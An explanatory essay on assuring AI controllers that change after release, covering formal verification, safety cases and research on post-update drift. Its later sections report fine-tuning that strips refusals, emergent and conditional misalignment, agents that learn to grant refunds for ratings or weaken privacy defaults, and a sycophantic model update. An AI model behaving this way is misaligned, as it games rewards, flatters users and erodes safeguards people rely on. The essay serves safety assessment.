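# Assuring AI controllers whose behaviour changes after release

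## How designers normally show that a controller is safe

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings and instructions into actions. It may be a hand-written program or a policy learned by an algorithm. Cars, trains, aircraft and surgical robots all depend on controllers whose mistakes can injure people, and engineers have a standard way of arguing, before release, that a given controller will not injure anyone. The designer turns the intended behaviour into a specification, a precise statement of what the machine must and must not do, and then shows that the controller meets it. This argument, from intent through specification to controller, is called the assurance chain.

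Verification means showing that a controller meets its specification under stated assumptions about its surroundings. To validate the controller, designers show that the specification and the system serve what people want. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, a car that never leaves the garage meets any specification that only forbids collisions, but it doesn't provide the transport people want.

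In *Safety Beyond Verification*, Srivastava and Fainekos give the central role to the designer, meaning the whole team or company behind a product. The designer writes the safety requirements, decides in which conditions the product may operate, and revises the design and specification until they match. Most engineered products do few things, which makes this easier because there are fewer behaviours to examine. After the sale, garages and maintenance firms supply the expertise that owners lack. For example, a driver who feels an odd vibration under braking can go to a local garage, where the mechanic already knows similar cars.

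### A car that must stop before an obstacle

To verify a controller, a designer needs the executable controller, a model of the environment and a safety property (Srivastava and Verma, *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*). A car driving straight towards an obstacle is about the simplest case that has all three.

A safety property states that some harmful condition never occurs. For a car that must avoid an obstacle, the property is "the car never reaches the obstacle". Anyone can check this against a run of the car, because it defines a set of forbidden states. Srivastava and Verma borrow a similar example from the verification literature, in which a car must be at rest when it reaches the end of its route. The forbidden states are those in which the car is at the end point and its speed is above zero.

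The environment model describes how the world responds to the controller. Here it needs only school physics. Speed changes position, acceleration changes speed, and full braking reduces speed by at least b metres per second every second. The value of b accounts for tyres, road surface and load. It is the braking the designer is willing to guarantee, which is usually less than the brakes achieve in good conditions.

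How much room does a car at speed v need? Braking at b, it stops after v/b seconds. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero over that time, so its average speed is v/2 and it covers v²/(2b) metres. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, a tutorial on a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion, get the same figure by integration and build a stop-sign controller around it. The design rule is that the distance left must always be at least v²/(2b). At 20 metres per second, with a guaranteed braking of 5, that means 40 metres; at twice the speed it means 160. (The distance runs to a line just short of the obstacle, so that a car stopping exactly on the line has touched nothing.)

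A car whose controller keeps this rule never collides. If the rule holds now, full braking would stop the car in time, because the stopping distance is no more than the distance left. During full braking, each metre of travel takes one metre off the distance left and at least one metre off the stopping distance, so the rule still holds a moment later. The controller may do something other than brake only when the rule will still hold afterwards. The rule therefore holds for as long as the car drives, and since a stopping distance is never negative, the distance left never falls below zero.

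Logicians call such a condition an invariant. Quesel and colleagues model the system as a loop in which the controller picks an acceleration and the vehicle then moves according to the laws of physics for a while. The proof must show that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies the safety property. The proof does not depend on how long the trip lasts or on any particular speed, a generality that no number of test drives can provide.

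Real controllers look at the world at intervals. If up to ε seconds can pass between decisions, and the car can accelerate at up to A in the meantime, the controller must leave room for the worst interval before it allows itself to accelerate. In the version that Quesel and colleagues derive, the condition grows to

distance left ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With the numbers above, a half-second interval and an A of 2, the 40 metres become a little over 54.

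A designer who does not know the rule can sometimes find it from a failed proof. Quesel and colleagues also ran the prover on a controller with no restriction on when it could accelerate. The prover could not finish the proof, and one of the remaining conditions was that the braking power must be at least v² divided by twice the remaining distance, which is the same rule rearranged.

The less a designer knows about a car's brakes, the more the controller has to limit the car's speed to keep it safe. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) considers a car approaching a wall from a distance D with a fixed but unknown braking strength θ. If the controller knew θ, it could enter at √(2Dθ). Since it does not, it can run a conservative trial in which it enters at the speed that a cautious value of θ allows, brakes fully and takes a noisy measurement of the deceleration. It can repeat the trial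 as often as needed without using up any safety margin. Until the measurements come in, a designer who can count on only half the true braking strength has to give up roughly 30 per cent of the speed.

A mistake in the environment model can also undermine the safety argument without anyone noticing. Quesel and colleagues give the example of a cruise control that must never exceed a set speed. Their first model let time pass only while the speed was at or below the set value. The prover accepted the controller, but it would also have accepted one that always accelerates, because the model made speeding impossible. The proof was valid but gave no evidence that the controller itself prevented speeding.

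### A real instance: adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a car's speed and its distance to the car in front. Loos, Platzer and Nistor verified a version of it for a whole highway in *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011). The obstacle now moves, so their invariant compares two stopping points. The follower's position plus its stopping distance, v²/(2b), must lie behind the leader's position plus its stopping distance, v²/(2B). Here v is each car's own speed, b is the weakest emergency braking that any car can be relied on for, and B is the strongest braking any car can achieve. Even if the leader brakes at B and the follower can only brake at b, the follower stops behind the leader.

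The theorem states that if every car starts at a safe distance behind the car ahead and all of them follow the control rules, no two cars ever collide. The proof starts with two cars, then extends to a lane with any number of cars, a lane that cars may enter and leave, and finally a highway with any number of lanes. Going from two cars to many is hard because small reaction delays can add up along a line of closely spaced cars, and a car between two others that are both changing lanes may be asked to slow down and speed up at the same moment. The proof covers such cases because each car keeps enough room to stop whatever the car in front does within the limits of its engine and brakes.

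Symbolaris' *Case Study*, the project's web page, says that a driving test would not be enough, because for any test course, however hard, some algorithms pass it and still make systematic mistakes elsewhere. That seems right, but the proof has limits too. The model assumes a straight road, accurate sensor updates within a fixed maximum delay, and accelerations that take effect at once. Loos and colleagues left sensor inaccuracy, curved lanes and time synchronisation to future work. They proved a control design safe in that model, which is a much weaker result than proving a car safe on a motorway.

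Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, took the same approach to a neural network that drives on a simulated highway. They proved a control envelope, a description of all the actions that keep the car safe, and then checked whether the network stays inside it. The same conditions can also be used to check a controller while it runs. The first problem was in the simulator. In the written specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's setup for the supplied networks, "brake" lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 got a new target of 15 and sped up. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that could brake directly, but the checker found that one unsafe as well, and it crashed 538 times in the simulator's default environment. In the crash they plot, braking would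 have avoided the collision. The envelope was sound throughout, but the program that drove the car did not match it.

### Deriving the controller from the specification

Designers can also start from the requirements. *Synthesis for Robots* (Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman, 2018) distinguishes verification, which checks an existing system against its requirements, from synthesis, which generates a system guaranteed to meet them. Engineers call such a system correct by construction. Synthesis takes a specification and a model of the robot, often with a model of its environment, and produces either a controller or a proof that the specification is not feasible. For the stopping car, a synthesis procedure would return the permitted accelerations for every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still stop. If the car started at 20 metres per second only 10 metres from the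 obstacle, the procedure would return a proof that no controller can stop it in time.

In *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016) derived cruise controllers from the requirements of the international ISO standard. They wrote the requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually hold. In doing so, they found that the standard's requirement to "maintain" a speed could mean never exceeding it or staying close to it, so they derived controllers for both readings. They also found a case that the standard leaves open, in which the car keeps switching forever between holding its speed and holding its gap. No controller can prevent a crash if a slow car may cut in right in front of a fast one, so they had to assume limits on such manoeuvres.

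Correct software still needs testing, but for different purposes. Nilsson and colleagues derived their controllers from a model that treats the car as a single point of mass, then tested them in an industry simulator with more than 30 continuous variables and on radio-controlled cars. They argue that because the software meets its specification by construction, testing can concentrate on whether the model fits the vehicle and whether the specification captures what people meant. The second check is called validation, and no synthesis tool does it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a correct-by-construction controller can still fail, because the guarantee holds only to the extent that the model resembles the world.

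### Safety cases, where proof runs out

The stopping car has to detect the obstacle, but no formula defines what a pedestrian or a fallen tree looks like to a camera, so nobody can prove that it will. Engineers handle such gaps with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument splits a top claim into smaller ones until each is supported by something an assessor can inspect. For the car, a proof supports the claim that the braking rule prevents collisions. Track tests in the wet and the dry support the claim that the brakes deliver b, measurements of the computer support the claim about reaction time, and trials with previously unseen images support the claim that the camera finds obstacles.

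The camera's part of the argument is the newest and the least settled. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) set out a six-stage method for building it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. With a learned component, representative data sets replace a detailed specification, so the designer has to defend the choice of data as well as the design. Their worked example is a road-sign detector. If it misses a stop sign, the car enters a junction at speed. If it reads a sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place, the car may stop suddenly on a motorway because of a sign meant for traffic on the exit. An accuracy score does not show that either error is dangerous. Paterson and colleagues therefore insist that safety claims make sense only for a particular system in a particular setting, so the argument no longer holds if the setting changes.

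According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators set goals, and operators had to show how they met them. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Habli and colleagues favour the method, but they concede that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking and that industries adopt it because it looks sensible. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft also highlighted the danger that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. A good safety case does, however, give outsiders a written list of assumptions to challenge.

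### The four assumptions

Proof, synthesis and safety cases all depend on four assumptions. The first two are that the designer knows the tasks and the surroundings. The car's designer knew in advance that it would have to stop for obstacles, and so could write that property down. The designer of a taskable AI system lacks this knowledge, because users set the tasks after release and the system works out its own behaviour for them. The designer must also know the surroundings well enough to put numbers on b and ε and to say which manoeuvres by other drivers the argument leaves out.

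Third, the designer has the executable controller, the code that commands the brakes. Srivastava and Fainekos note that conventional verification and validation assume access to this code. A description of the code is a poor substitute, as the "brake" command that made a car speed up shows. Fourth, the controller stays the same. A theorem about the stopping car covers one program, or the family of programs that follow one braking rule. If the manufacturer retrains the network, or ships an update that accelerates where the old version braked, the proof still holds for the old controller, which the car no longer runs.

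## Finding which step of the assurance chain no longer holds

A change to a controller usually leaves some of the old evidence valid. If a manufacturer retrains the network that steers a car, the track tests of the car's brakes still count. The assessor has to find out which of the designer's assumptions the change has broken, and which evidence depended on them.

### A procedure for the assessor

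The work takes five steps:

1. Record exactly which system the evidence describes, including its code, learned parameters, instructions, tools, permissions, stored memory and surroundings.
2. For each piece of evidence, list the parts of that system it depends on.
3. Compare the record with the system now in use.
4. For each difference, decide which of the designer's four assumptions it breaks (known tasks, known surroundings, access to the executable controller, and a controller that stays the same).
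5. Keep the evidence that depends on nothing that has changed. Review, repeat or discard the rest.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out the record-keeping in detail. (Its author is Vishal Kumar Srivastava, an independent researcher, not the Siddharth Srivastava who wrote with Fainekos and with Verma.) Assessors mark each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral, and each change as a patch, minor or major. A major change to a critical dependency makes the evidence void, a minor change requires a new test, and a patch requires only that a person confirm the evidence still holds. The response is one step milder for a relevant dependency and two steps milder for a peripheral one. If nobody has listed what a piece of evidence depends on, any change larger than a patch requires a new test.

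Nobody has tested whether this scheme leads to better decisions, and Srivastava acknowledges that it does not account for the combined effect of many small patches. It also relies on people listing the right dependencies. In the worked example, an invented customer-service agent pays refunds, and a separate server blocks any above the limit. A major update to the agent's language model voids the evidence that this block works, but only because the evidence record names the model as a critical dependency. Since the check runs outside the model, one would expect it to work whatever the model does.

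Sometimes the assessor cannot tell whether a claim still holds. *EA-Graph* (2026), a study of coding agents that keep records of what they have verified, gives a claim a separate verdict, unsettled, when a component has changed and its new content is unavailable. An assessor needs that verdict whenever a supplier announces a new version without disclosing what is in it. The study also compared notes in ordinary prose with records tied to the exact content of files. With the smaller of two models, the tied records produced better scores in all seven artificial software projects. The experiment was small, but it favours recording exact versions over describing them.

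### Five kinds of change

Srivastava and Fainekos use the example of a hospital robot that delivers medicine. The robot can change in five ways, which break the assurance chain in different places.

In the mildest case, the code does not change. A nurse asks a robot for a delivery to room 12, and an hour later a porter asks for clean linen. For each request, the robot's planner synthesises a new controller, with its own route and sequence of actions. The planner's designer did not know either task in advance, had never seen the building and could not examine either controller. Evidence about the planner's code, the motors and the brakes still holds, because these have not changed. Records of earlier deliveries count for less, since the next order may be unlike any of them.

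If the robot also learns in use, its planner changes. It might learn that one corridor is crowded at noon and start to avoid it. The knowledge that verification relies on then changes while the system runs, which *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a workshop report, calls perhaps the most remarkable difference from conventional safety-critical systems. The evidence still holds for the parts that learning cannot alter, such as a speed limiter on a separate circuit.

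Reinstalling the old software may not undo what a system has learned. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), memories, learned skills and external files can retain the influence of an update after someone has removed its source. A technician who restores last month's software but leaves the robot's memory in place has not restored the robot that the hospital tested. There is little research on this. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and similar systems. The system did not adapt at all in 209 of them, and only 14 were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time.

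An update from the manufacturer breaks the assumption that the controller stays the same. The manufacturer is well placed to repair the damage, because it knows what it changed and can rerun its old tests and proofs. The hospital is poorly placed to do this. Srivastava and Fainekos note that an update can leave users unable to tell whether the system still does their tasks in their surroundings. An update can also void evidence about a component that nobody touched. Britto (2026), in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, describes a proof that depends on an assumption about an interface which later changes. Similarly, the stopping rule for a car assumes that at most ε seconds pass between decisions. If an update to other software on the same computer doubles that interval, the proof no longer covers the car, even though the braking code has not changed.

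The situation is worse when someone other than the manufacturer modifies the robot. A contractor might fine-tune its language model (train it further on the hospital's own data), rewrite its standing instructions, or connect it to the pharmacy's ordering system. The manufacturer no longer has the complete executable system, and the contractor may not have the manufacturer's evidence. New tools can also add tasks the designer never considered, so Srivastava evaluates the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and data. In the invented refund example, a note among the documents the agent retrieves leads it to order a refund above the limit, but its reply to the customer looks normal, so a test that scored only the replies would miss the error.

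New instructions and tools don't change the model's parameters, so earlier tests of the bare model still hold, but they give little indication of what it will do with a new tool. Fine-tuning does change the parameters, and only measurement can show how far it shifts the behaviour that the maker tested. Limits enforced by a separate mechanism still hold after either kind of change, as long as the contractor has not altered the mechanism. Mirto and colleagues add that agents often depend on ordinary-language descriptions of tools, which work like contracts but have no formal specification and can change without notice.

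The hospital may also change what it wants, for example from fast delivery to saving battery power. A proof that the controller meets the old specification is still correct, but that specification no longer describes what the hospital wants, so validation has to start again. Evidence about the brakes and the floor plan still holds. A planner can take the new objective as an input, but a policy trained for the old objective needs retraining, which changes the controller too. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists updating the verification after a change of requirements as an open engineering challenge.

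| What changes | Assumption that fails | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to produce again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system computes a new controller for each task | The designer knows the tasks and surroundings and has the executable controller | Proofs about the planner; tests of hardware and physical limits | Checks of the behaviour for this task |
| The system learns in use | The controller stays the same | Evidence about parts that learning cannot alter | Tests of learned behaviour, including the effects of stored memory |
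| The maker updates the system | The controller stays the same | Evidence that depends on nothing in the update | Proofs and tests of the changed parts and of parts that rely on them |
| A user or third party modifies it | The designer has the executable controller, and it stays the same; new tools may add unknown tasks | Limits that a separate mechanism enforces; tests of the bare model, unless someone has fine-tuned it | Tests of the complete system with its new instructions, tools and permissions |
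| The objective changes | The designer knows the tasks | Evidence about hardware and surroundings | Validation of the specification, then verification against it |

### Why more verification is not enough

Srivastava and Fainekos argue that verifying more tasks before release and repeating the work after each change does not work for taskable systems. A designer can list the expected behaviours of a product that does few things, but people buy a taskable system to do things its designer did not list.

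The designer can still verify properties that should hold for every task and in every building, such as limits on speed and acceleration. Srivastava and Fainekos consider such limits necessary, but the limits are not sufficient. The hospital robot can obey them all and still take critical medicine to the wrong room or fail to bring life-saving medicine in an emergency.

The designer cannot fix this by adding "never deliver to the wrong room" to the specification. Which room is wrong depends on the order, the patient and today's ward list, and the designer has none of these. Anyone could write down the stopping car's forbidden states in advance, but nobody can write down the robot's until the nurse gives the order.

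The designer doesn't have the controller either. The code available before release does the planning, and the commands sent to the motors are generated only later, for a particular order in a particular building. Srivastava and Fainekos add that practical planners nearly always produce suboptimal plans and that users often don't know a robot's physical limits, so it may not behave as they expect. They conclude that the question has changed from designers asking whether an implementation meets their specification to users asking whether it is safe to give their own system the task they have in mind.

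Product support fails for a related reason. A mechanic can help a driver because a car has a finite number of components with specific functions, and because lessons from one car apply to thousands of others. If every hospital's robot has adapted to its own wards, an engineer who spends a month establishing that one is safe learns little about the next. Srivastava and Fainekos consider that effort infeasible.

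How far this holds depends on how much the copies differ, and Srivastava and Fainekos give no measurements. Robots with the same planner but different maps can share nearly all the evidence about the planner, while robots that have each been learning for a year may have little in common except their hardware. The argument is therefore much stronger for systems that learn in use than for those that only plan.

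Some engineers would look for safety outside the AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that assurance should aim for safe use of AI rather than safe AI. A hospital could, for instance, have the robot carry medicine in a locked drawer that opens only when a nurse scans the right patient's wristband. Even if the planner then sent the robot to the wrong room, nobody there would get the wrong medicine. But the lock would not help a patient waiting for life-saving medicine if the robot never arrived.

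### Four gaps between a wish and its result

In their 2025 tutorial, Srivastava and Verma divide the gap between what a user wants and what the user gets into four smaller gaps. Suppose a nurse wants a patient to have an antibiotic by noon.

The gap between intent and specification is the difference between what the nurse wants and what the nurse says. The nurse says "take this to room 12", but the patient moved to room 14 that morning.

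In the step from specification to objective, software turns the order into a formal goal or a score for the planner to maximise. The goal might be "the tray is in room 12", which omits the deadline. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar translation by giving language models 581 programming problems in plain English and asking for formal specifications. The best model succeeded on 77.8 per cent, and the other frontier models on 51 to 58 per cent. Some of the faulty specifications accepted wrong outputs, so a proof against them could have certified a wrong program. Newer models probably do better, but programming problems state their requirements far more carefully than a busy nurse does.

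If the objective is right but the behaviour is wrong, the fault is in the planner. It may have the right room and deadline and still choose a route that is too slow. Even when the computed behaviour is sound, the real outcome can be wrong because of something in the building, such as a lift that is out of order or a ramp where the tray slides off.

Engineers knew about parts of this problem long before taskable systems. In 1997 Zave and Jackson distinguished requirements (what people want to be true in the world), specifications (what the machine should do about it) and domain knowledge (what is true of the world anyway). A machine can meet its specification and still fail the requirement because somebody was wrong about the world. Specialists deal with this before releasing a conventional product, but the problem recurs with every order given to the hospital robot, and a nurse with no training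 in writing specifications has to resolve it.

To locate a failure, the assessor compares each record with the one before it: the order with what the nurse wanted, the formal goal with the order, the plan with the goal, and the log of the delivery with the plan. Checking only the result can miss a failure. *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (Twist, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar chain for AI agents that do research. It describes a system that reproduced a target accuracy of about 0.89 but used different evaluation data and a different procedure from the experiment it was repeating.

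### Verifying the planner, or each plan

A designer who cannot examine the controller can still examine the planner that will produce it. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2020) examines a planner that translates a planning problem into a logical formula, passes the formula to a solver, and decodes the solution into a plan. Abdulaziz and Kurz verified the translation in both directions with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. They proved that any plan the decoder returns is valid, meaning that each action is possible when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal. This holds for every problem in the permitted format, including problems not yet posed.

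They also proved that if a plan within a given length exists, the formula has a solution. When they used their planner to test an established one, Madagascar, they found that Madagascar sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed. In a hospital, a fault like that could make the robot refuse a delivery it could make. The verified version was about ten times slower.

This answers part of Srivastava and Fainekos's argument. They give physical limits as an example of what designers can still verify, but designers can also prove that every plan will achieve whatever goal the planner is given. For planners of this kind, such a proof closes most of the gap between objective and behaviour. The proof does not cover a planner that has learned or been updated since.

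Checking each plan does cover that case, because the check doesn't depend on how the plan was produced. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) points out that a checker should be simpler than a planner, and so easier to inspect. It also warns that planning languages are ambiguous, so people can disagree about which plans are correct. The method doesn't work for a neural network that picks one action at a time, because the network produces no plan to check.

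A valid plan may still be dangerous. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) shows how to check whether any plan for a given goal could break a safety rule. In its model of a microwave oven, starting the oven with the door open causes an error. A checker that ignores the goal reports this as a danger. But if the goal is to heat food, no sound planner would choose that sequence, because it never leads to heat. Including the goal in the check leaves only the dangers that a planner could produce. The method assumes that the planner adds no unnecessary actions. Each result covers one goal and one starting state, so the hospital robot would need a new check for every order. A computer could run these checks automatically, but someone would still have to supply the safety rule.

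Even a verified tool depends on unverified parts. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) lists those in the system it describes, including the program that reads the problem, the compiler and the hardware.

The larger difficulty is that all these methods start from the goal and the model of the world they are given. If the nurse names room 12 by mistake, a verified planner produces a valid plan for room 12 and a verified checker approves it. Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that only the user can decide whether a specification is correct. Asked to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might return 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, and either could be what the user meant. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) has the same limit, because comparing the user's description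 with the specification cannot reveal any part of the intent that the description leaves out.

The real outcome can also still differ from the computed behaviour. Engineers who synthesise robot controllers often write specifications saying that if the environment behaves as they assume, the robot does its task. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) points out that the guarantee no longer holds when an assumption fails, such as one about where the obstacles are. A second check does not help if it relies on the same assumption, and Britto warns that several apparently independent pieces of evidence can repeat one error. For example, if the robot's planner and its plan checker both use a floor plan that swaps rooms 12 and 14, the checker will approve a delivery to the wrong room.

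## Measuring what updates, fine-tuning and continued learning do to tested behaviour

Developers cannot prove that a language model will refuse every request to help with a crime, so they rely on tests. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, send it hundreds or thousands of them, and count the harmful answers. The count applies only to the version they tested. Once someone changes the model, the assessor needs to know its drift, the difference between what a system does now and what it did when last assessed. Researchers have measured drift after several kinds of change, and models that did well on tests before a change often no longer do well after it.

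### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Companies fine-tune general models to make them better at particular work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether a model's refusals survive this. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model that anyone can download. The training data were Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday questions and answers. Before and after training, they sent each model 330 requests that the makers' own usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the answers for harm. The share of answers with the worst grade rose every time:

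| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues gave the model the same standing instructions before and after fine-tuning, so the instructions cannot explain the rise in harmful responses. Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8 per cent to between 20 and 22, still far above the rate before fine-tuning. Someone who wanted to remove the refusals could raise the rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Both models are now obsolete, and these figures do not show how current models would behave.

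A single before-and-after figure can also mislead. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on the same two collections. They ran each training setup five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. Harmful answers to 440 unsafe requests rose in every case. But a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on four passes through Dolly complied with 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another.

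To test whether any further training weakens refusals, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself and then trained it on its own answers. Harmful answers rose much less, and after one pass through the Dolly questions they fell below the original level. New content therefore seems to cause most of the increase. The risk is lower for data that resemble what the model already writes, but companies usually fine-tune because their data are different.

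### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. When they then asked it about things unrelated to code, it sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general. The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting answers, and 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

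Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. Since any fine-tuning can do some harm, they fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code for comparison. Both copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". For that opening, the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 ended the friendship, while the insecure-code copy described tracking the person down with a gun. They trained every model with two random seeds. Only two of the 12 showed the effect with both seeds, and three more showed it with one. Both of the models that showed it consistently had more than 200 billion parameters, so studies of the small models that most researchers can afford may understate the risk.

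They also identified early stopping as a possible remedy. In five of the seven affected training runs, the model had learned at least 90 per cent of its task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early would have avoided it with little loss of task learning. It is unclear how widely this applies. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. When Schreiber and Goldstein attacked their early-stopped models with hostile prompts, one of them, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) accordingly describes early stopping as removing the effect in one model and only suppressing it in another.

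Some apparent cures for misalignment come from flaws in the experiment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted the second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the resistance disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar.

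The most troubling result for an assessor is that a model can pass its tests after a repair and still be misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three remedies: mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterwards, and adding an instruction to the training examples that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. All three reduced or eliminated misaligned answers to standard questions. They then rewrote the test prompts to resemble the bad training data. A GPT-4o model whose training data contained 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3 per cent when its standing instructions asked for answers formatted as Python code.

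The cue can be innocent. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. The remedies are still worth using, because they also lower the rate of misaligned answers when the cue is present.

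Most of these experiments exaggerate what an ordinary customer would do, since no hospital would knowingly train its assistant on sabotaged code. The diluted mixtures are closer to real data, in which a few bad examples may go unnoticed among thousands of good ones. Better behaviour before fine-tuning does not seem to protect a model from becoming misaligned. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models that had learned from different mixes of text about AI all became misaligned after fine-tuning, although some had behaved much better than others before it.

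### Agents that learn from their own work

An agent's behaviour can change without its maker or customer doing anything. The agent may keep notes on past tasks, write its own tools, or train itself on problems it has invented. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after such learning, and called it "misevolution" when it led to harm.

One coding agent worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down the strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for malicious code before this exercise and 54.4 per cent when it could read its notes, although its model's parameters had not changed. When it was told to treat the notes only as reference, it refused 66.9 per cent. In a second experiment, a program rearranged the steps of a coding system to improve its scores, and refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per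 cent. The new arrangement, which looked harmless, produced three answers and chose among them. It tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which was sometimes also the most harmful.

The speed of the change also varied. Models that trained themselves on their own problems became less safe gradually over 200 training steps, but a simulated customer-service agent stayed stable for 50 rounds and then changed abruptly. Between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions per check in that experiment, so it shows that sudden drift can happen but not how common it is. They also found that, across eight models, agents created unsafe tools or used tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. This widely quoted result is weaker evidence of drift because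 there was no earlier measurement to compare it with.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful tasks after letting them collect notes from harmless tasks only. With the notes, all seven models tested carried out more of the harmful tasks on all three benchmarks. The researchers ruled out longer instructions as the cause by replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length for five of the models. On a test of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o complied with 37 per cent at the start, 51 per cent with its notes, and 38 per cent with the extra instructions. Notes on successful tasks describe how to complete them and rarely mention when to stop. Including past refusals in the notes made the agents safer, but they then also refused harmless requests.

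*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used the best control so far, comparing each learning agent with a frozen twin, the same agent with its ability to update itself switched off. Both worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and finances. Learning made the agents more useful but less careful. They completed 47.2 per cent of the later tasks, against 35.7 per cent for the twins, but one agent rewrote a tool so that it hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

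The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the twins failed none, but this overstates the difference because Das and colleagues had searched for tests that a learning agent would fail and its twin would pass. A fairer comparison counts every version of a test that the search tried. The learning agents failed 1,105 of these 3,435 attempts and the twins failed 833. Even this larger set leans towards tests that the learning agent fails, so neither figure estimates how often an assistant in ordinary use would do harm.

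There is even less evidence about systems whose parameters keep changing during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) that frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale. The measurements so far come from research prototypes.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it uncritically praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans.

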